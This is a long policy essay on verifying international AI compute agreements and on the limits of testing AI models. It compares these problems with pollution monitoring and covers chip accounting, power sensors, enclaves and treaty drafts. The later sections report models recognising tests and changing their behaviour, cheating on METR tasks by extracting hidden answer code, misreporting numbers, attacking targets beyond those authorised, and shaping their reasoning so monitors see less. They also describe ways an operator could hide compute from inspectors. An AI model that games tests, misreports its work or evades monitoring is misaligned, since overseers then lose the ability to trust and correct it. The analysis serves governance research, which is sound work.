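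AI training releases no gas that distant instruments could trace, as they traced CFC-11, but chips are easier to follow than most goods. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies worldwide. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of hoping to discover secret data centres.

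### Compute accounting

The compute used on a cluster of chips is a simple product:

chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that they achieve in practice. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. It performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

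If the operator declares only nine-tenths of this work, the undeclared tenth is about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The whole cluster would reach the EU threshold in just under three days.

Counting the chips shows only how much computing the cluster could have done. If an outsider can't tell whether utilisation was 35% or 45%, the estimate ranges from 2.7 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a gap of nearly eight times the EU's level. An outsider also can't tell from the total how the operator divided the computing between uses. The same chips could have spent the three months answering customers' questions or training a new model.

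Electricity readings have a similar problem, because the energy a chip needs for each operation depends on what it is doing. Using measurements from NVIDIA's A100 chips, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated that even a perfect power meter could not, on its own, rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. A real machine may not be able to reach this worst case, but they estimate that an operator could hide at least 0.41 times the declared capacity.

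When the verifier had much more access, including the ability to rerun the declared work under observed conditions, the figure fell to 0.059. That is much lower, but still too coarse for a cluster of this size. At full speed, the 100,000 chips could perform about 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the A100 result carried over, the verifier could miss 5.9% of those operations, or 4.6 × 10^25, which is more than four times the EU's level.

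In compute accounting, the operator uses its own records to declare every large job its chips ran. The verifier checks that those jobs happened as described, for example by rerunning random segments of a training run to see whether the results match. It then checks that the declared jobs account for nearly all of the chips' time. Similarly, a financial audit checks that each payment is genuine and that the payments add up to the money that left the bank.

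### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to carry out these checks, which they call layers because each, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself and back up the others. Their working paper, from the research organisation RAND, draws on 18 expert interviews but has not been formally peer reviewed.

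| Layer | What it observes | What it could catch | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips' own signed records of the code and data they ran | Work that the operator hid or misdescribed | Some features exist, but they are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
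| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and similar signals, combined with reruns | More computing than the operator declared | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Any violation that employees know about | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Any violation that employees know about | Could start soon |
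| National intelligence | Informants, communications and computer networks | Violations at declared or secret sites | In use for other treaties |

Security features in the chips could give the most complete picture, because the chip records the activity. But the party under inspection owns the chip, and a company in a rival country may have designed it. Such features also have a mixed security record. In 2020, for instance, a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection of an Intel security chip that had a high official certification. If the features in existing AI chips prove inadequate, they may be impossible to repair, and replacing just 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

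Separate devices avoid part of this problem, because inspectors can choose the supplier and add the devices to existing data centres. However, the devices are less precise because they observe a chip only from outside. Baker and colleagues think the devices suit agreements in which a small fraction of undeclared computing would matter little. But in the largest clusters, as the earlier calculation shows, a small fraction can be enough to train a model that the law treats as risky.

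Verification methods that rely on employees to report violations need no new hardware, and a large AI project has many people who could do so. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. A formal programme could offer rewards and have inspectors meet employees regularly, so that anyone who reported a violation would not stand out. How well this works depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal or frightened they are. Some OpenAI staff are reportedly already afraid to speak to outsiders. Automation may also leave fewer people who know what a company is doing.

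Combining layers helps because they fail for different reasons. If three layers each have an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, together they catch it 87.5% of the time. The layers are unlikely to be fully independent, since an employee too frightened to report a violation may also hide it in an interview. But a plot to defeat the sensors would need people to carry it out, and one of them might report it.

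Extra layers of verification help only if they cover the weakest part of the system. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of violations in known data centres but only 20% of those in secret ones. A government that wanted to cheat would presumably use a secret data centre, so adding another sensor to the known ones would not make it more likely to be caught.

### What inspectors can do without new technology

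Most of these techniques need years of research, but Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for them. For example, a future chip might prove its location by replying to servers around the world that time its answers. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip. Inspectors could check where chips are now by visiting the data centre, counting them and installing cameras to show whether anyone takes them away.

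Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If 1% of the chips a company declares are missing, a random sample of 300 will include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. This assumes that the inspectors choose the sample themselves and can identify each chip by a number that is hard to fake.

Physical access is less helpful for finding out what the chips are doing, because a rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training a model or serving one. Scher and Thiergart suggest changing the hardware to make the difference easier to inspect. An operator could connect chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger volumes of data that groups need to exchange to train a model together. Inspectors would then mainly have to check the connections,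 without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, though it would also rule out some legitimate uses of the chips.

The argument depends on governments letting the inspectors in, and Scher and Thiergart say they assume strong political will. Designers of AI treaties have mostly made the same assumption. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and only four include monitoring devices in or beside the chips.

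### Tests in 2026

Researchers have begun to test the analogue sensors. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip running 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software classified the work as training, inference (running a finished model) or non-AI with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to the software.

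They also tried to disguise training in four ways. For each disguise, they tested a detector prepared with examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% under the fourth, which rose to at least 98% when they added another rule. These results are encouraging, but a determined government would probably try more than four disguises.

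Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. He recorded the chip doing permitted work, then had software flag anything that looked different. On the test day, the chip interrupted its permitted work with 188 hidden episodes of training, lasting from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The software detected all of them, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

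The monitor depends on its reference recordings, much as Surat's smokestack monitors depended on honest calibration. With one faulty reference, it missed all 188 episodes without raising an alarm. Inspectors can check for such faults by running some training themselves and seeing whether the monitor detects it, but Kimpson found that this misses some kinds of fault.

Kimpson also tested only one chip, using a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If each of the 100,000 chips in a data centre produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, and a real system could ignore alarms that did not occur on many chips at once. This might work well, since a large training run would affect thousands of chips, but it still needs to be tested on a cluster.

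These tests and the study of hidden computing by Kimpson and colleagues suggest that power readings are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing than how much. The readings could therefore help enforce a ban on training at a particular site, but they are less useful for enforcing a rule that allows training up to a limit.

Network monitoring is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a gateway that would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a broader system that operators could add quickly to existing data centres. One aim of the paper is to find out where other researchers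 disagree.

Experts differ on how soon such systems could be ready. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that countries could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That may be right, but funding has been small compared with the billions of dollars that a single large AI data centre costs. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for verification hardware and related work.

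### Why inspection can threaten the inspected

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control agreements are rare because inspections reveal too much. A country needs to see enough of its rival's forces to know that the rival is complying, but the same information may help it attack. An agreement is possible only if each country can safely give enough access to prove that it is complying.

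Some weapons meet this condition more easily than others. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers. Satellites could count the launchers from a distance, so neither side had to reveal how its missiles worked.

Counting AI chips is a little like counting missile launchers. It shows roughly how much computing power a country has, but not what the country has learned to do with it. Checking what a developer trained is much more sensitive, because the inspector may need the model's weights, code and data, and a rival who copied them could use the model immediately. Companies also worry that inspections could expose their trade secrets. Even METR's unusually broad access at Anthropic excludes the design of the models. The audits that Illinois will require should be easier than treaty inspections, because a state can compel a company to cooperate, but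 auditors will still have to protect the company's secrets.

### Checking a secret without seeing it

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that is supposed to keep its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. It could let an inspector test a model without obtaining a copy:

1. The developer and the inspector both read the test program and agree to it.
2. The developer encrypts its model and the inspector encrypts the test questions, so that only this program, running in the enclave, can read them.
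3. The enclave runs the test and signs the result, which shows which program produced it.
4. Only the agreed result leaves the enclave. It may be as little as "pass" or "fail".

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a demonstration of this kind of auditing by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AISI and Anthropic. It argues that code can be safer than human inspectors because people remember what they see, whereas both sides can check every byte of a program to make sure it keeps only the information it needs.

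The demonstration shows that a willing company and a friendly government can use the method, but not that it would survive an attack by a hostile state. Both sides can inspect the program, but they also have to trust the chip it runs on, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. One alternative is a small, separate cluster for testing. The inspector would supply and operate its chips, while the developer would guard the building and control what information left it. This would let both sides protect what matters to them, but somebody would have to build these clusters first.

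Agreeing on a fixed program also limits what an inspection can discover. A human auditor who sees something odd can ask another question, but each answer reveals a little more confidential information. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually do the auditing, because the parties could erase an agent's memory afterwards, though both sides would first have to trust the agent.

Another approach is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. For example, a developer might prove that a certain answer came from a certain model while keeping the model's weights secret. Unlike an enclave, this method relies on mathematics rather than the chip's physical security.

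The main obstacle is the amount of extra computing these proofs require. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Yonadav Shavit's view that they are too inefficient for training runs of this size. The full text of *A System Overview* treats them as a "tentative plan B" in case they mature. A proof also shows only that a particular computation took place, so inspectors would still need compute accounting to check that the operator did nothing else.

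Proving which version of a model is running is a more modest use of verification that may come sooner. Participants at a workshop on AI verification thought developers could already do this, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Customers and auditors could then tell whether the model in use is the one that evaluators tested, although the evaluation itself would be no better. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that would sign a model's outputs so that others could trace them to it. Companies have their own reason to want such verification, because it could also reveal whether an employee or an intruder had tampered with a model.

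### What a treaty might require

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits:

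| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring needed |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The cluster in the earlier example would pass the upper limit in about seven hours, so inspectors could hardly enforce it by estimating a data centre's total compute at the end of each quarter. The draft instead gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, mainly to check whether they are training new models or running existing ones. Secure monitoring features in the chips would later reduce the need for visits.

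The 16-chip rule covers computing outside those facilities. At the speeds in the earlier example, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the upper limit but about 18 days to reach the lower one. The rule therefore protects the ban on large training runs much better than it protects the approval requirement.

Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient today, but accept that the political will does not exist. Their confidence depends heavily on inspectors having constant access and on intelligence agencies finding the chips that already exist. Arms control offers many precedents for inspection. A blog post from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) draws on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties to recommend a mixed, three-layer inspection system for AI. But a missile treaty usually limits objects that inspectors can count, while a treaty on AI would also have to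 limit what people do with the chips.

Governments would also need a reason to accept the inspections. Belfield proposes an international agency whose members could import advanced chips only if they followed its rules. This would penalise countries for refusing inspection, at least while few can make such chips themselves.

The draft treaty also restricts some AI research, because better algorithms could let a developer train a dangerous model without exceeding the compute limits. A researcher can store a new algorithm on a laptop or simply remember it, and power meters will not detect it. Inspectors would have to rely mostly on interviews and whistleblowers for this part of the agreement.

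## Which lessons from pollution and disease control apply to AI?

Most of the conditions under which measurement changes behaviour seem to hold for AI companies as well as for polluters. Both respond to the consequences they expect from a measurement, and both have reasons to prefer a lenient checker. The comparison is weakest on gaming tests, because an AI model can recognise a test and behave differently without anyone at the company planning it.

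### The six conditions

Attributing a measurement to a model is easy when it comes from a test, because the tester knows which model they are testing. It gets harder once people are using the model. Someone who receives a fraudulent email usually can't tell which company's model wrote it, and anyone can run a model whose weights are public. Attribution is therefore more practical for rules about testing and release than for rules about harm.

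Belief matters at least as much for AI, because outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model that only its developer can run.

Developers run most AI tests themselves, so the results usually reach someone who can act on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring that pages staff who can stop a job, and tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) that can block internal use. Outside testers such as AISI can often only publish their results.

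Measurements of AI also need to have consequences, and developers need to be able to afford the response. A developer can restrict a model's hacking functions fairly cheaply, but a pause of several years might ruin the company. Holden Karnofsky attributes the pressure on Anthropic's higher thresholds to this kind of cost.

Tests also need to be hard to game, and on this condition AI differs most from the earlier cases.

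### Decide the consequence before the test

A government that tests AI models should announce beforehand what each result will lead to. The NSA's hacking test is an obvious place to start, because a high score now leads only to a label and voluntary early access. Congress could instead require a developer whose model exceeds a set score to delay general release until an outside team has tested the safeguards.

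The best objection to attaching penalties to AI tests is that the tests are too unreliable. Heavy penalties based on poor tests would stop harmless models and give companies more reason to dispute the results. The shutdown of Fable 5 may have been a mistake of this kind. But the response can depend on how strong the evidence is. A doubtful result might lead to a second test or limited access, and only a confirmed one would block a release. This would also make it easier for a company to admit a bad first result.

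### Let someone else choose the checker

The White House accord and the Illinois audits both call for outside checks, and a central fund like the one suggested for the Great American AI Act's verifiers would suit both.

Current contracts give AI developers a lot of control over outside evaluations. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve the published report. METR writes that this requirement did not change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, and METR warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, on terms the two organisations negotiated. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some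 reason to be tactful, even if its staff are honest.

However, independent evaluators could lose the company's cooperation. OpenAI let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and told it about incidents inside the company. OpenAI might tell a regulator's appointee only what the law required. METR sees value in trying out evaluations without the friction of formal oversight. This is a serious objection, but voluntary access can also be limited. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with an older model. A law could set a minimum level of access and let companies offer more.

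### Make missing data costly

A regulator could apply Surat's missing-data rule to compute accounting by treating any chip time that a developer can't explain as part of its largest training run. In the earlier example, the undeclared tenth of the cluster's work would by itself exceed the EU's threshold, so the developer would have a strong reason to keep complete records. Similarly, if a company withheld a model's reasoning from an outside evaluator, the evaluator could assume that the model had failed every check that required it.

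Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold data, such as their customers' privacy. Regulators would also find it hard to choose a value to substitute for the missing data. A chimney has a maximum plausible emission rate, but nobody knows the most dangerous thing an untested model could do. A rule that assumed the worst would ban every model with incomplete records. A milder rule would apply the next stricter set of safeguards until the company supplied the data.

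### Capability scores are only proxies

An AI capability score is a proxy for risks that experts dispute, whereas soot is a physical quantity that is widely agreed to be harmful to breathe. The same capability can also be useful. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps people fix them as well as exploit them.

Two tests of what seems to be the same tendency can also disagree. OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face break-in to build a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Yet in AISI's simulation of difficult hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. A regulator that had seen only OpenAI's result could have concluded that Astra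 does not go beyond its authorised targets.

Gasser and colleagues recommend measuring different aspects of performance separately, because a single combined score can hide the fact that a model has become safer in one respect and worse in another. This is sensible, though it also gives a company more scores to choose from when it wants a flattering one.

The contrast with pollution is only partial, because governments still disagree about how strictly to limit carbon dioxide, and some AI tests come close to measuring the hazard itself. For example, testers can see directly whether an attack on a computer system works, which may be one reason why so many of the clear cases where a test changed a model's release involve hacking.

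### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model with this awareness may hide dangerous abilities or act more cooperatively than it otherwise would. Researchers look for signs of awareness in the model's written reasoning or internal activity.

The published rates vary widely with the model and the method. The Astra figures below come from its system card. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen's study of six models. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 appears in cheema's post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

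| Model | What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning that mentioned a test, in Apollo's tests | 41.1% to 50.6%, depending on reasoning effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, in replays of real work | 9.6% |
| Six models studied by OpenAI | The same, in one safety test | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| The same six models | The same, in comparable real use | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signals linking awareness to a choice the model made | 43% |

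Three earlier Claude models scored between 32% and 36% on the last measure. Apollo found little misbehaviour but concluded that this was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra's rates were high and the testing period was short.

Written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The rate also depends on the test, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports extremely low rates in its own tests. To get an upper bound, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank them correctly about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each commercial family did best.

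A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence is that it can do so in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

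Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite pattern when they tested whether models respect warnings. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. How a model interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts when they identified the purpose correctly, but in only 23% when they interpreted it as a test of resisting malicious instructions. The test cases and real cases were only roughly comparable, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

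For a regulator, not knowing the direction of the error is worse than a known bias. Volkswagen's software always made the cars look cleaner, so a regulator who knew about it could tell which way to correct the figures. cheema complains that Anthropic publishes how often its model is aware of being tested but says little about how the model's behaviour changes. Running the same test with and without a cue, as peralice did, would be an easy way to start measuring that change.

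### Three readings for one model

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026 ran into a different kind of gaming. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

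| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Its usual rule makes sense for estimating how much legitimate work a model can do, but a safety regulator might worry that it understates the danger, since breaking into a test's hidden files is a hazardous skill. However, counting a stolen answer as success at a week-long task overstates what the model can do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

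METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because the independent measurement had failed, METR had to rely partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, along with the long-term trend in AI progress.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. By the same reasoning, a future model with a clean record might be either better behaved or better at hiding its misbehaviour. peralice nearly missed cheating by Fable 5.2, at first assuming that the grading software had flagged it in error. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers used in its solutions.

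### Is this kind of gaming new?

Gasser and colleagues argue that AI tests, unlike other measurements, are not separate from what they measure. The companies that build the models also shape the tests, and benchmark results feed back into training. To cheat on emissions tests, Volkswagen's engineers had to understand the test, design a trick and install it. Gasser and colleagues write that in AI "nothing stands between evaluation and the model’s adaptation to game it".

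Pollution control has also lacked separation between those who measure and those who are measured. Gujarat's auditors worked for the plants they inspected, and Chinese cities ran the air monitors that Beijing used to judge their leaders. AI seems to differ in that a test can be gamed without anyone deciding to cheat. At Volkswagen, prosecutors could find people who knew about the software used to cheat emissions tests, and any of them could have reported it. If a model learns to game tests during training, there may be no guilty employee and no potential whistleblower, which makes enforcement harder. A law could deal with part of this problem by making developers responsible for misleading test results whether or not anyone intended them.

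Some evidence suggests that models need no instruction to recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six openly available models, including versions of one of them, Olmo, saved at successive stages of training. Olmo already showed awareness of being evaluated after its initial training, and this awareness grew when developers trained it on example answers. It then stayed stable, which fits less well with the idea that models keep adapting to tests. However, the six models are small, and OpenAI reports that reasoning about grading or monitoring increased slightly during Astra's training.

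### Tests that wear out

AI tests often stop being useful within months, whereas a smokestack monitor can serve for years. OpenAI has dropped two of its tests for prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material a model reads, because recent models do too well on them. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a test setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Peralice found that a cue about testing changed Fable 5.2's behaviour, only four days after writing about models that lacked that ability.

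Surat's pollution board spent about three years getting reliable readings from its monitors. An AI test that took as long would probably be too easy by the time it was ready. A law that names the risk and the body that chooses the tests therefore seems better than one that names a specific test.

Gasser and colleagues propose that every major evaluation framework should expire unless someone shows that it still measures what it was meant to measure. They also want institutions whose main job is to check the tests, as Transluce is now doing on a small scale at OpenAI. Expiry dates would discourage regulators from relying on outdated tests, but if a test expired before a replacement was ready, a developer that wanted no test would benefit. To prevent this, the old restrictions could stay in force until a new test was available.

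### Harm that nobody can repair

An operator can close a leaking valve after a satellite detects the leak, but a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them or after a thief has copied them. Deaths from a weapon built with a model's help are also irreversible. Fines are a weak deterrent against the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has.

The difference is one of degree, because escaped methane keeps warming the climate after a leak is repaired, and a released AI model can sometimes be withdrawn quickly. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours of the government's demand. But where harm is irreversible, a measurement is useful only if it comes before the harm. For AI, that favours testing before developers release a model, and sometimes before their own staff use it widely. It also favours controls on who can copy the model's weights, because these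 don't depend on a test being right.

### What is easier to check about AI

Gujarat's regulator had to watch hundreds of plants, whereas only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so an inspector could plausibly visit all of them. The small number of chip suppliers also makes oversight easier. These advantages could shrink if training gets cheaper. A small industry also has a drawback, because evaluators with few potential clients may be reluctant to offend any of them.

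The greatest practical advantage in measuring AI is that software can be logged and rerun, whereas a factory cannot repeat its past production with a different filter to compare the emissions. To compare two models, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' records. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had both models produce that turn, while another model simulated the software tools. The company's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

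The replay was an imperfect copy of real work. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes the improvement more credible, although OpenAI owned the records, ran the replay and supplied the monitor.

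Logs may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about the form or content of their written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among passages of similar length, Astra succeeded 61% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16%. A model with this kind of control could hide more from whoever reads the log. So far, OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

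### Is the bottleneck measurement or political will?

Steinhardt thinks a lack of tools holds back AI regulation more than a lack of will does. His strongest point is that testing is expensive, and he notes that METR often spends months of staff time on a single set of tests. If testing became cheaper, as solar power has, companies might do much more of it without a political fight.

Cases where a good instrument exists but nobody uses it are one test of the claim, because better measurement cannot be what is missing there. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre today if governments let them in. Evaluators could also have much better access without new technology, as METR already does at Anthropic. Mowshowitz points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit evaluators. He notes that OpenAI presents its agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning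 Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI could also have given up its contractual right to block some of METR's conclusions.

When the question is how a model will behave in situations that matter, weak measurement limits governments more than a lack of power or will does. Even a government with full powers to stop a release could not tell from Apollo's tests whether Astra was safe. The Fable episode suggests that officials can be very willing to act, yet do so on a result that may have shown nothing new.

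A lack of political will looks like the more immediate obstacle to access, independent checking and penalties, because all three could begin with existing instruments. Better tests might make politicians more willing to act, but they don't guarantee it. The EU and the United States could see the same methane plumes from space, yet the EU kept its methane law while the United States postponed its programme. But Steinhardt was advising people with technical skills, who can probably do more by building a better test than by trying to pass a law.
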